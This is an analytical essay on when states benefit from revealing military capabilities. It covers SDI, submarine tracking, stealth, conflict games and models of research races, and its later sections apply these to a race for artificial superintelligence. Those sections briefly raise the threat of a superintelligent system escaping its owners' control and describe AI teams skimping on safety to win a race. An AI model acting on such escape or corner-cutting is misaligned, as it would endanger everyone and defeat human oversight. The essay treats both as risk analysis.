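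Podvig also concludes that SDI complicated arms control more than it advanced it. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on drastic cuts in nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI research to the laboratory. In February 1987 he stopped making a treaty on intermediate-range missiles conditional on limits to SDI, and the two countries signed one that December. If fear of SDI had been driving his concessions, he would probably have insisted on those limits for longer. Dropping the demand makes more sense if he had come to think the programme was less dangerous than it had first seemed.

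SDI may well have worked indirectly, by reminding Soviet leaders how far behind their economy was and so strengthening the case for reform. But Gorbachev had many such reminders, including low oil prices, the war in Afghanistan and shortages at home, and the documents do not show that this one was decisive.

### When it pays to reveal a secret weapon

Gilpatric and Reagan could speak freely because the Soviet Union could do little with what they said. Green and his co-author Austin Long study a harder case, which they call clandestine capabilities. Unlike a tank, which still works after the enemy learns about it, a clandestine capability exploits a weakness the enemy has not noticed and may stop working altogether once the enemy repairs that weakness.

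In an interview for International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long returns to the two conditions for disclosure described earlier, that the owner can replace the capability and that the rival would struggle to counter it. A capability that meets neither should stay hidden. If it meets only one, the decision depends on estimates, such as how long the rival would need to repair the weakness.

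Green and Long describe two opposite cases from the early 1980s. According to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military command, including command of nuclear forces. Washington kept it secret because it had no substitute and the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited. But in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed intercepted Soviet radio messages to prove that Moscow was lying. This was less risky because the United States had other sources of this kind and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change to their communications.

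Green and Long's main historical example is American tracking of Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the United States could follow these submarines better than Moscow realised. It guarded the secret closely because it had no other source of warning as good and expected the Soviets to fix the problem quickly if they found out. John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for Moscow, gave the secret away. According to Long, the Soviet Union then developed missiles of much longer range and kept its submarines near home, where it could protect them. By the 1980s the Americans had recovered much of their ability and had reason to think the Soviets would struggle to build truly quiet submarines. This time American admirals testified about it openly to Congress. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets that the mountain of American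 industrial and military power "was too high to climb".

Long judges these disclosures fairly effective, but the evidence is stronger on American intentions than on Soviet reactions, since the Soviet Union kept launching large missile submarines through the 1980s. The earlier events also have a rival explanation. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, agrees that better American tracking mattered, but points out that longer-range missiles allowed Soviet submarines to stay in home waters and that the Soviet navy had long preferred defence.

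In *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), David Allison and Stephen Herzog object that disclosing a capability may help the technology spread, as well as prompting countermeasures, and Green and Long reply. A rival that cannot protect its submarines from a new sensor may still be able to build the sensor once it knows that the idea works, and so may a third country that the display was never aimed at. The framework of uniqueness and slow countermeasures may partly answer this objection. An advantage that comes from decades of industrial experience, such as quiet submarines, is hard to copy even when everyone knows it exists. An idea that a competent laboratory could reproduce is a much worse candidate for disclosure, even if the rival would be slow to find a defence.

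A state can also reveal what it can do and hide how it does it. Holmes recommends, for instance, showing that a navy can hit ships from a certain distance while keeping the missile's details secret. The United States seems to have tried this with stealth aircraft, which are hard to see on radar. Green and Long describe an American campaign in the 1980s that fed Soviet spies misleading technical information while leaving them in no doubt that stealth was real. A 1988 CIA assessment found that the Soviets had come to understand the threat better, but it found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting such aircraft.

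Displays can also make a force look stronger than it is. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships, with their missiles and guns visible on deck, looked stronger than better American ships that stored missiles in their hulls. A government that reveals its true strength may therefore be competing with rivals that only look strong.

Experts also disagree about timing. In CSIS's formal model, a state can gain from revealing a weapon during a crisis, because a rational opponent will then think less of its chances and may back down. Long sees limited value in such a disclosure unless the state can lock in the political gain, since the rival may give way, repair its weakness and return to the dispute two years later. According to CSIS, the political scientist Robert Axelrod doubted that peacetime disclosure was worth much, because a surprise is most valuable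 in war. The Gilpatric speech fits Long's warning fairly well. It came during the Berlin crisis but did not settle the dispute, and Khrushchev tried to make up the deficit within a year.

### Displays meant to waste the rival's money

The Soviet submarine fleet's expensive retreat towards home was partly a benefit to the United States. Mahnken suggests pursuing such results deliberately, by choosing capabilities that the rival thinks important, that would take it great effort to counter, and that its bureaucracy would respond to predictably.

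Mahnken's main example is Soviet air defence. The Soviet Union spent more on it than on nuclear weapons between 1945 and the early 1960s, and afterwards gave it about 15 percent of its military budget. American strategists could therefore expect a new bomber to draw more Soviet money into radars and interceptors, which could not attack the United States. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defence, claimed in 1987 that American bombers had forced the Soviets to spend over $120 billion on air defence. Mahnken adds that the Soviet air defence budget grew by 8 percent a year after the F-117 stealth fighter entered service in 1983.

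These figures are weak evidence about the effect of deliberate disclosure. The Soviets had spent heavily on air defence for decades, so only the increase could be a response to stealth. The Pentagon did not acknowledge the F-117 until November 1988. The Carter administration had announced in August 1980 that the United States was working on stealth, partly to answer critics of its decision to cancel the B-1 bomber. Soviet planners could also draw on press leaks and spies. Mahnken shows that American aircraft made the Soviets spend more, but building the aircraft would have had that effect with or without a strategy for revealing them.

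In one programme, officials clearly wanted the rival to spend money. Between February 1983 and June 1984 the US Army ran four tests of an interceptor meant to hit a missile warhead in flight. The test directors planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that Soviet observers would think it had hit. In the first three tests the interceptor missed by too much for the trick to work. For the last test they removed the explosive but lit up the target to make it easier to find, and then reported a success. Mahnken writes that the deception began as a way to hide the true state of American progress from the Soviets and grew into an attempt to make them spend money. The Pentagon ended the deception because the misses had made the system look unreliable, discovery would have damaged the American reputation for technology, and the trick took up staff and was hard to manage. Podvig's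 evidence suggests that it achieved little, since the Soviet Union chose the cheaper response.

Whether a display of this kind succeeded or was a failure of deterrence depends partly on what its owner wanted. Only plans written beforehand can settle that, because an official whose display provoked a build-up has every reason to say later that he meant it to. It also depends on what the rival buys. The owner loses little if the rival buys interceptors that can only defend the rival's own territory, but missiles or battleships put the owner in more danger and will probably make it spend more too. Relative costs matter as well. Mahnken thinks the United States could afford inefficient contests with the Soviet Union because its economy was so much larger, but would need a strongly favourable cost ratio against China.

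A weapon that looks like a waste of money can still alarm the rival that provoked it. In the 1950s and 1960s the United States worked on fast, high-flying aircraft such as the XB-70 bomber, and the Soviet Union developed the MiG-25 interceptor in response. The Americans then dropped the XB-70 as a weapon, and Mahnken lists the MiG-25 as an example of leading a rival into a wasteful investment. But Western observers mistook the MiG-25 for a formidable all-round fighter, and their fear of it helped shape the American F-15. In September 1976, when the F-15 was already in service, a Soviet pilot defected to Japan in a MiG-25, and engineers found that it was heavy, short-ranged and poor at close combat.

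## Why does the same display make one rival build and another back down?

Two rivals can learn the same thing from a display and still respond in opposite ways. Suppose both conclude that the side that staged it will probably keep arming. A rival that mainly fears being caught unprepared now has more reason to arm, while one that hoped to get ahead of an unprepared opponent has less, because the opponent will be ready. In a small game from economics that formalizes this reasoning, whether the rival becomes more or less inclined to arm depends on what it would lose by being the only side unarmed and what it would gain by being the only side armed. Nobody can measure either well, and a display often changes them.

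### The conflict game

Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, an economics article from 2012, study two sides that choose at the same moment between a hawkish action and a dovish one. The hawkish action could be anything from buying weapons to sending soldiers into disputed territory. Here it means building a weapon, and the dovish action means refraining. Building costs c. A side that builds while the other refrains gains m, and a side that refrains while the other builds loses d. The payoffs to one side are:

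| | The other side builds | The other side refrains |
|---|---|---|
| This side builds | −c | m − c |
| This side refrains | −d | 0 |

Let p be the chance, as one side sees it, that the other will build. If it builds, it expects m(1 − p) − c. If it refrains, it expects −pd. Building is therefore the better choice when

m + p(d − m) > c

The left side of this rule is the benefit of building. It rises with p when d is larger than m and falls with p when d is smaller.

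A display changes p, the rival's estimate of the chance that the owner will build the weapon in earnest. The rival has to guess this even if it already knows that the weapon exists. Suppose that building costs the rival 5 and that the display raises p from 0.2 to 0.6. If the rival has little to gain from arming alone and much to lose from being caught unarmed, say m = 2 and d = 10, the benefit of building rises from 3.6 to 6.8, so a rival that was refraining now builds. If instead m = 8 and d = 2, the benefit falls from 6.8 to 4.4, so a rival that was building stops.

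When d is larger than m, each side is more inclined to build if it expects the other to build, and economists call the actions strategic complements. When m is larger, that expectation makes each side less inclined to build, and they call the actions strategic substitutes. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, treat d as a measure of fear and m as a measure of greed.

Strategic complements correspond roughly to Jervis's spiral model, and strategic substitutes to his deterrence model. In 1978 Jervis used two older games to make the same distinction. In the Stag Hunt, hunters do best if they all stay at their posts to trap a stag, but each will run after a rabbit if he thinks another is about to. In Chicken, both sides dread a collision, so each gives way if it is sure the other won't.

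Some rivals will respond the same way whatever the display reveals. With m = 2 and d = 10, a rival whose cost of building is 1 will build at any p, and one whose cost is 12 never will. Tirpitz looks like the first kind, since he had settled on three large ships a year before HMS Dreadnought had even gone to sea. The Soviet Union, which decided not to copy Reagan's missile shield, may have been closer to the second, since a country that can defeat a shield cheaply loses little by not having its own.

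The two sides in a contest may also respond differently to each other's aggression. Baliga and Sjöström cite research by Jaeger and Paserman on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, which found that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it.

### How a few determined builders frighten the rest

The examples take p as given, but a side has to estimate it from what it knows about the other. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, each side knows its own cost of building but only the range of the other's. Suppose m = 2 and d = 10, as before, and costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 9. A side with a cost below 2 builds whatever it expects the other to do, and the chance of facing such a side is 22 percent. That chance makes building worthwhile for any side with a cost below about 3.8. The chance of facing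 a builder is then 42 percent, which makes building worthwhile at any cost below about 5.4. Two more rounds of this reasoning raise the limit to about 8, and the next raises it above 9, so every side builds.

Both sides are therefore certain to build, even without seeing a display, although more than three-quarters of the possible opponents would prefer not to build if they knew the other side wouldn't. This outcome can be avoided only if some possible opponents would never build. If costs range up to 20 instead of 9, half of the possible opponents have costs above d, and only about one side in six builds.

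With strategic substitutes, the same uncertainty makes the more peaceful types back down for fear of facing a determined builder, which encourages the bolder types to build.

### A third party who wants a fight

The 2012 article is mainly about outsiders who inflame a conflict. Baliga and Sjöström's examples include Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped set off the second Palestinian uprising, and the attack on the Indian Parliament in December 2001 by militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency. In the model, an extremist in one country can only make a public statement. Everyone knows that he wants his own government to be aggressive and the other government to stay passive. He knows how his government's leader weighs the costs, but the other government does not.

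If the actions are strategic complements, an extremist can start a conflict by talking. He makes a provocative statement only when his own leader is wavering and would build out of fear. The other government understands this, concludes that the leader is about to build, and builds too, unless its costs are very high. The leader expects this response and builds. Both leaders end up worse off than if the extremist did not exist, but neither can safely ignore him, because his statement contains true information about one of them.

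The extremist's silence also does harm. The other government infers from it that the leader is not a waverer and must be either very peaceful or already determined, so it considers a determined leader more likely than before. A second extremist, in the other country, does not necessarily make things worse, because his statements also give information, which can make the first extremist's job harder.

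If the actions are strategic substitutes, the hawkish extremist has no influence, because any statement that made the other government more likely to build would push his own leader towards backing down, which he does not want. A pacifist can have an effect by holding a peace rally, which signals that the leader will give way. The other side then becomes bolder, and the leader does give way. It is unclear whether this makes peace more likely overall.

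The result still holds if there is a little doubt about which kind of game the two sides are playing. But if the other government is quite likely to back down when provoked, the extremist can no longer start a spiral.

### When the owner does not know which rival it faces

A rival may also consider attacking, which the basic game does not allow. *The Hobbesian Trap* includes a model in which a small country may or may not have weapons of mass destruction and a great power decides whether to attack it. A fearful great power attacks when it thinks the weapons probably exist, while a greedy one attacks when it thinks they probably do not.

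A small country that knows whether it faces a fearful power or a greedy one can invite inspectors to reassure the first or show its weapons to deter the second. If it doesn't know, either move is risky, and it may do best to reveal nothing. Suppose a greedy power attacks only if it puts the chance that the country has weapons below 30 percent, and a fearful one only if it puts the chance above 60 percent. Any estimate in between keeps both from attacking. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that compulsory inspections could make war more likely by removing this uncertainty, contrary to the usual view of arms control.

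Saddam Hussein hid the truth about his weapons of mass destruction both in the early 1990s, when he had them, and in the late 1990s, when he did not. Keeping rivals unsure was dangerous, since the stated purpose of the 2003 invasion was to disarm Iraq. If a fearful power would attack when it saw at least a 20 percent chance that a state had such weapons, and a greedy one would attack when it saw less than a 30 percent chance, no amount of doubt would keep both of them away.

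### When attack has the advantage

The sizes of m and d depend partly on geography and weapons. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited (d) drives the security dilemma most strongly and varies a great deal between states. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait to see whether a disturbance in Europe was dangerous, because the sea gave it time. Austria had strong neighbours and would have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor showed itself, so it wanted to police its neighbours' politics, which alarmed them.

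A state can also lower d for its rival. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts argued that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened shelters. Moscow would then have less reason to panic at an American display, though Washington would lose some of its power to coerce.

The two conditions that Jervis thought decisive, who has the advantage and whether observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, combine to produce four situations:

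| | Observers can't tell the weapons apart | Observers can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack has the advantage** | The most dangerous case. States need weapons that threaten others, and a peaceful state looks like an aggressor. | Peaceful states can set themselves apart, and others will probably get some warning of aggression, but attacking is still tempting. |
| **Defence has the advantage** | States still alarm one another, but each can make itself fairly safe at a cost that others can match. | The safest case. States can buy protection that threatens nobody. |

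A display should therefore cause the most alarm in the top left cell. A rival learns little about whether a state intends to attack from the shelters that protect its missiles, but a missile accurate enough to destroy such shelters may be meant either to begin an attack or to deter one.

An advantage for the attacker makes both d and m larger, so it is less obvious whether it produces strategic complements or substitutes. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström 2019) models two states that share a territory. Each can demand more or accept the present division. If only one makes a demand, the other can concede or fight, and the state that moved first may be more likely to win. The actions are strategic complements if moving first is a big advantage and war does fairly little harm, and strategic substitutes otherwise. This is because states usually mind losing land they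 hold more than they value gaining the same amount, so a larger first-mover advantage adds more to d than to m. If leaders see the land as a single prize that they must win whole, the advantage adds more to m than to d, and the game is like Chicken.

A very costly war also makes the game like Chicken, since a state can avoid war by giving way. Raising the cost of war from a low level still makes conflict more likely at first, because each side expects the other to concede more. Baliga and Sjöström note that the resemblance to Chicken depends on a state being able to make itself safe by backing down. If states fear a surprise attack even after they back down, a high cost of war can make their actions strategic complements instead.

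They also consider missile defence, which makes war less damaging for the side that has it. A powerful enough shield could turn a contest like Chicken into one in which each side's fear increases the other's. This is another argument, besides McNamara's, for a limit like the ABM Treaty of 1972.

Leaders respond to what they believe about weapons, and they may be wrong. In 1914 the German and British governments thought attack had the advantage, but trench warfare soon proved them wrong. Scholars also dispute the theory itself. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, uses a formal model to argue that a growing advantage for attack can sometimes lead to better outcomes. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, points out that when defence is clearly better, supposedly the safest case, aggressors will buy defensive weapons too, so buying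 them is little evidence of a state's motives. He concludes that states can show peaceful aims without endangering themselves only when observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones and neither attack nor defence has the advantage.

### Does a race to superintelligence belong with the spirals?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to artificial superintelligence, an AI system that would vastly exceed people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper is addressed to Americans who want a crash programme to build one before China does. They assume that the first state to have superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and say that they also make the race extremely dangerous. A rival that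 saw itself losing might attack first. A system able to defeat the world's armies might escape its owners' control, and if it did not, the few people who controlled it could overthrow their own democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or Stag Hunt. Each state would rather that nobody raced, and would race only if it expected the other to. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 to each side if both refrain, 1 to each if both race, 2 to a side that races alone and 0 to a side that refrains alone. Subtracting 10 from every payoff gives the conflict game with m = 1, d = 10 and c = 9. The actions are strategic complements, and a state should race only if it thinks the other is more than 8 in 9 (about 89 percent) likely to race. This high threshold fits their view that inspections could be far from perfect and still keep states from racing.

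But another example in the same paper points to a much lower threshold. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers equally disastrous. Katzke and Futerman agree that a government concerned with its own survival would go ahead. On those numbers, it should race whenever it puts the chance of a Chinese system above 10 percent. Both examples have strategic complements, so in both a Chinese display would push the United States towards racing, but a modest hint would be enough here, while the display in the earlier example would have to be almost conclusive.

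The disagreement over a crash programme is therefore mostly about c, the danger of building superintelligence even if you win. Katzke and Futerman would add the risks of war and a coup to the 10 percent, and if the total exceeded 20 percent, the United States in their example would hold back. People who think control is likely and war unlikely would put the total lower, so they could accept the whole trust-dilemma argument and still want to race.

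Whether the situation is a trust dilemma depends on what governments want. If they seek only survival, m is small. But Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on using AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A government that wanted superiority for its own sake might have an m larger than c, and would then race even if it were sure the other side would not.

A government might also give way if two competing projects would probably lead to war and it thought that giving way would prevent it. A rival's display could then make it stop, provided that it had been racing for the prize in the first place. Giving way would not help, however, if the main danger were someone else's system escaping control, since that would also threaten the state that had given way. This shared threat is the strongest reason for treating the race as one of strategic complements, but Katzke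 and Futerman decline to estimate how likely such a loss of control is.

Katzke and Futerman suggest that rational governments would need little enforcement, because each would see that the other had no reason to cheat. *The Hobbesian Trap* gives a reason to doubt this. It describes a spiral that begins with a small chance that the other side is determined to build, and grows because neither side can rule that out. Katzke and Futerman avoid the problem by assuming that governments are well informed and can show one another that they are rational.

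Jervis's question about telling weapons apart arises here too. Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general would probably fail because military and civilian systems are nearly indistinguishable, but that a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the largest data centres. They concede that this could change if developers learned to train such a system across many sites or with much less computing power. Companies also use very large data centres to train models they sell to the public, so an inspector might easily see the buildings and still not know what they were for.

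### What the game leaves out

The rule treats c, m and d as fixed, so a display can affect only what the rival expects the other side to do. Real displays also teach rivals about the technology. Suppose a successful test shows which approach works and cuts the rival's cost of building from 5 to 3. With m = 2 and d = 10, the benefit of building at p = 0.2 is 3.6, so the rival now builds although it is no more frightened than before. With m = 8 and d = 2, the benefit at p = 0.6 is 4.4, so a rival that the display would otherwise have discouraged also builds. Proof of feasibility can therefore start a race in either kind of game, and a government that displays a weapon to deter an opportunist may mostly help him.

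Displays can change the other quantities too. HMS Dreadnought made older battleships less valuable, which gave Germany more to gain from a burst of shipbuilding.

The game also ends after one move, whereas a race needs several. A side that gives way once may be harder to deal with later, as the Soviet Union was after it withdrew its missiles from Cuba. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* includes a version with two rounds, in which a state that loses territory in the first is more likely to fight for it in the second. In Baliga and Sjöström's numerical example, each side has a 20 percent chance of making a demand if there is only one round, but neither makes a demand in the first round if a second will follow. Baliga and Sjöström warn that this would change if one side were strong but held very little land, or if taking land made a state stronger.

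Each side in the game has only two choices, so neither can look for a cheap countermeasure or propose a treaty. The 2012 version also gives both sides the same m and d, although a rival that needs ten years to catch up is in a very different position from one that needs six months.

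## Does it matter how far behind the rival finds itself?

How far behind a rival is affects its response to a display, but not always in the same direction. Economists who model research races usually find that competitors work hardest when they are close, and that one far behind tends to give up. But a display also proves that the capability is achievable, which may draw in a distant rival that had doubted it. In most models of safety in races for dangerous technologies, a narrow gap tempts both sides to skip precautions. A wide gap can be more dangerous, though, if the trailing side dreads losing and still has some chance of winning.

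### What a display teaches

*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) reviews the early economic models, in which firms must complete two stages of research to win a prize. Grossman and Shapiro, and separately Harris and Vickers, found that firms are most willing to increase their effort when they are close to each other. A little extra work can decide whether a firm level with its rival wins the prize, while a firm far behind would probably spend the money and lose anyway.

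A later paper, *Optimal Dynamic Contests*, qualifies the claim about the leader. In its model, two players keep spending effort until one opens up a lead of a set size. The leader always works harder than the follower, and its effort either rises with its lead or rises and then falls. The follower works less but never stops completely. Both kinds of model suggest that a rival will slow down if it learns it has fallen far behind, but they differ on whether the leader will relax.

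All this assumes that everyone knows the project can succeed. In a model by Choi, which Song and Zhao also describe, firms don't know how hard the first stage is. When one firm completes it, the other learns that the stage is easier than it might have been, which helps the firm that is behind.

In *Designing Dynamic Contests* (2019), Kostas Bimpikis, Shayan Ehsani and Mohamed Mostagir study a contest whose participants learn whether a project is feasible from their own work and from their rivals' progress. News of that progress reduces their doubts, but it can also make the laggards work less. The organiser therefore has to choose when to release this news, and can do so by giving prizes for intermediate steps, since everyone learns from a prize that somebody has got that far.

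Here is a hypothetical comparison of the two effects. Suppose a laboratory thinks a project has a 20 percent chance of being feasible, and gives itself a 50 percent chance of finishing first if it is. Its overall chance of winning is 10 percent. A rival then demonstrates a prototype. The laboratory now knows the project is feasible, but puts its chance of finishing first at only 15 percent. Its overall chance of winning has therefore risen to 15 percent, so it has more reason to work on the project than before, even though it has learned that it is behind. It would have less reason only if its chance of finishing first fell below 10 percent.

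A display should therefore encourage a laggard most when the laggard had seriously doubted that the technology would work. Hiroshima fits this well, since Beria had distrusted both his spies and his scientists. Sputnik fits it badly, because the Americans already had a satellite project and knew that a satellite was possible. They learned from the launch mainly that they were behind.

If doubt that a goal is achievable holds a rival back, hiding a success may discourage it more than showing one. Song and Zhao model two firms working on a first stage that may be impossible. Each pays to stay in the race and can leave at any time. A firm that solves the stage can publish the solution, which earns a reward but lets the other firm use it, or keep quiet and start on the next stage alone. Suppose both firms initially think there is a 50 percent chance that the stage is possible. Enough time then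 passes that, if it were possible, there would be a 75 percent chance that one of them had solved and published it. If neither has published, their estimate should fall to 20 percent, while an announcement would raise it to 100 percent.

In the model's equilibrium, a firm publishes an early success, conceals a later one, and quits if it has found nothing after a long time. It conceals the later success because it hopes the other firm is about to give up. This is the reverse of deterrence by display, since the leader drives out its rival by letting it believe the goal may be out of reach. Song and Zhao also mention research on patent races in which firms publish results to show commitment or to drive out risk-averse competitors. Which approach works better probably depends on whether the rival worries more about the project failing or about coming second.

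### Racing by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is about how careful competitors are, whereas the models so far are about how hard they work. It describes teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, each of which can go faster by skimping on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues later extended the model to races in which luck also plays a part.

In their version, two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has a capability, a number that stands for its existing resources and is fixed during the race, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety, and the state with the better performance is more likely to win. The winner then uses the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. A winner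 with a safety of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and the technology works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival wins and the technology works, it gets 1 minus its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at an enmity of 1 it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Decisiveness is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If L is a state's lead and D is the decisiveness, its chance of winning is

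1 / (1 + exp(−D × L))

With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52 percent of the time when D is 1, 73 percent when D is 10, and 99 percent when D is 50.

Armstrong and colleagues study the case in which the better performance always wins. Suppose both states know that the gap between their capabilities is g, and the leader chooses a safety of s. To overtake it, the laggard would have to set its own safety just below s − g, and its payoff from winning would equal that safety. If it let the leader win, it would get (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity. The laggard therefore prefers to lose as long as s is no more than g/e. The leader chooses a safety of g/e, the highest level that doesn't tempt the laggard to overtake, or complete safety if g is at least as large as e.

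With an enmity of 0.9, the results are:

| Known gap | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The gap is measured as a fraction of the performance the leader would lose by being completely safe, so a gap of 0.1 means the leader is ahead by a tenth of that loss. Nobody knows how to place a real race on this scale. The figures show the direction of the effect and how steep it can be, but they don't predict how often close races end in disaster.

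Under the same formulas, suppose the leader's capability is 1, enmity is 0.9, and each state knows only its own capability. The leader then chooses a safety of about 0.53, which gives a 47 percent risk of disaster. If both states learn each other's capabilities and the laggard's is 0.9, the leader cuts its safety and the risk rises to 89 percent. If the laggard's is 0.4, the leader raises its safety and the risk falls to 33 percent. In this example, revealing the gap makes the race safer only if the gap is larger than about 0.47.

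In practice, when a state shows what it can do, usually only its rival learns the gap between them. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider only settings in which both states are equally well informed, and they leave disclosure and spying by the states themselves to future work.

### When knowing more makes the race more dangerous

The model has three information settings. In the first, neither state knows any capability, even its own. In the second, each knows only its own (private information), and in the third, both know both (public information). To calculate the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues assume that each state's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum. When this maximum is high, differences in capability matter more than differences in caution. The table gives the risk of disaster for two states with an enmity of 0.9, calculated from Armstrong and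 colleagues' formulas for a race that the better performance always wins.

| Highest possible capability | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72% | 82% | 81% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

The race is safest when neither side knows how capable it or its rival is. A state that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race or spoil a victory it would have had anyway. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this situation, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which route would lead there. A successful demonstration can end that ignorance by showing rivals which method works, so that they can judge how well placed they are to use it. In the middle row of the table, that knowledge alone would raise the risk from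 20 percent to 49 percent.

The comparison between private and public information is less clear. With private information, a state takes large risks only if its own capability is low, so a reckless winner emerges only when both states are weak. With public information, two strong states will also take large risks if they are close in capability. When capabilities vary widely, two states are more likely to be close than to both be weak, so public information is riskier. When the highest possible capability is at least 1 + e, the formulas make public information riskier if that capability also exceeds ((1 + e)² + e²) / (3e). Emery-Xu and colleagues print (1 + e)³ instead of (1 + e)², which appears to be a mistake.

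Emery-Xu and colleagues mainly add that this ranking depends on decisiveness. When luck plays a larger part, two states that know they are level gain less by cutting corners and quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability change their behaviour more slowly. In the main example, which has the enmity and highest capability of the table's middle row, public information is safer until decisiveness reaches about 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. Above that value, public information is riskier, although the two risks are almost equal again in the extreme case shown in the table.

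Public information is therefore more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high, and not always then. In the first row of the table, the better performance always wins, yet public information is slightly safer. Armstrong and colleagues found that the safety advantage of public information in such cases is larger when enmity is low. With an enmity of 0.5 and a highest capability of 0.5, the risk is about 67 percent with public information and 78 percent with private information.

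Two other results matter for displays that many rivals see. Armstrong and colleagues found that adding competitors always makes a race more dangerous if everyone knows everyone's capability. In the first row of the table, going from two teams to five would raise the risk with public information from 81 to 91 percent, because the two best teams are likely to be closer in capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider races in which the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Both sides then take less care, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

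### Do the historical cases fit?

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four cases, which they sort by whether the gap was public and how large the trailing side thought it was:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear programme | High risk: the missile race of the 1950s |
| **Public information** | High risk: the space race | Low risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

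The space race fits the claim that a close rival hurries, since the United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik. But the model is about hurry that endangers everyone, and a failed satellite launch did little harm beyond the launch pad. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that the space race was less dangerous than many others. They cite the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as evidence that it still carried some risk, but that accident happened long after the race to the moon was over.

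Their account puts the missile race in the opposite corner of the table because the Americans had only Soviet claims to go on. Both cases start in October 1957 and involve the same Soviet rocket, but the distinction is defensible. Sputnik proved that the rocket worked but did not show how many the Soviet Union had. It is less clear that the model explains what the United States did next. Their evidence is the size of the American missile force by 1965, which measures spending. The model holds each state's resources fixed, so a state can go faster only by giving up safety. It therefore cannot represent a state that responds to a display by doubling its budget and keeping all its precautions, even though that state has joined a race in the ordinary sense.

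They also suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly sharing what it could do. McNamara's remark that the United States would have built a smaller force with better information supports this. A truthful account would have shown that the Soviet Union was behind, and in the model the United States could then have relaxed because its lead was comfortable. But the Americans kept building after they learned most of the truth in September 1961.

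South Africa is hard to place in the table because it had no close competitor that its secrecy could calm. Its first weapon was an ordinary fission bomb, not a thermonuclear one as Emery-Xu and colleagues describe it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is their example of states that know they are far behind and decide not to compete. They cite Argentina and Brazil, which could have built nuclear weapons and did not. But they also say that members receive civilian nuclear technology in exchange and that a state that raced would risk international retaliation. Either incentive could explain the restraint even if the gap were small. They attribute North Korea's decision to build a bomb to its greater enmity.

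In the nuclear cases, a state could also benefit from finishing second. The model leaves this out, because its race ends when one side wins and the loser gets only what its rival's victory leaves it. The Soviet Union was four years behind the United States in 1949, but its own bomb was still worth a great deal to Stalin. Pakistan tested more than fifty years after the Americans. Learning that a rival is far ahead should discourage a state only if the leader's success would take away most of the prize.

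Emery-Xu and colleagues' most convincing historical example concerns decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published their work on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments knew enough to forecast roughly when a bomb would be ready. The United States then greatly increased its spending, which reached 0.4 percent of national income in 1944. It went ahead with the first test in 1945 although the physicist Edward Teller had once feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. This is only partly evidence of corner-cutting, because the project's scientists had checked Teller's fear and found it improbable. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg's point that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose, which competition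 with Germany can't explain.

### When the laggard gambles

In the models discussed so far, a close race is the most dangerous kind if both sides know their positions. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a different answer with a model in which states can wait. States learn over time how to make a technology less risky, and each must decide whether to deploy it now or keep learning.

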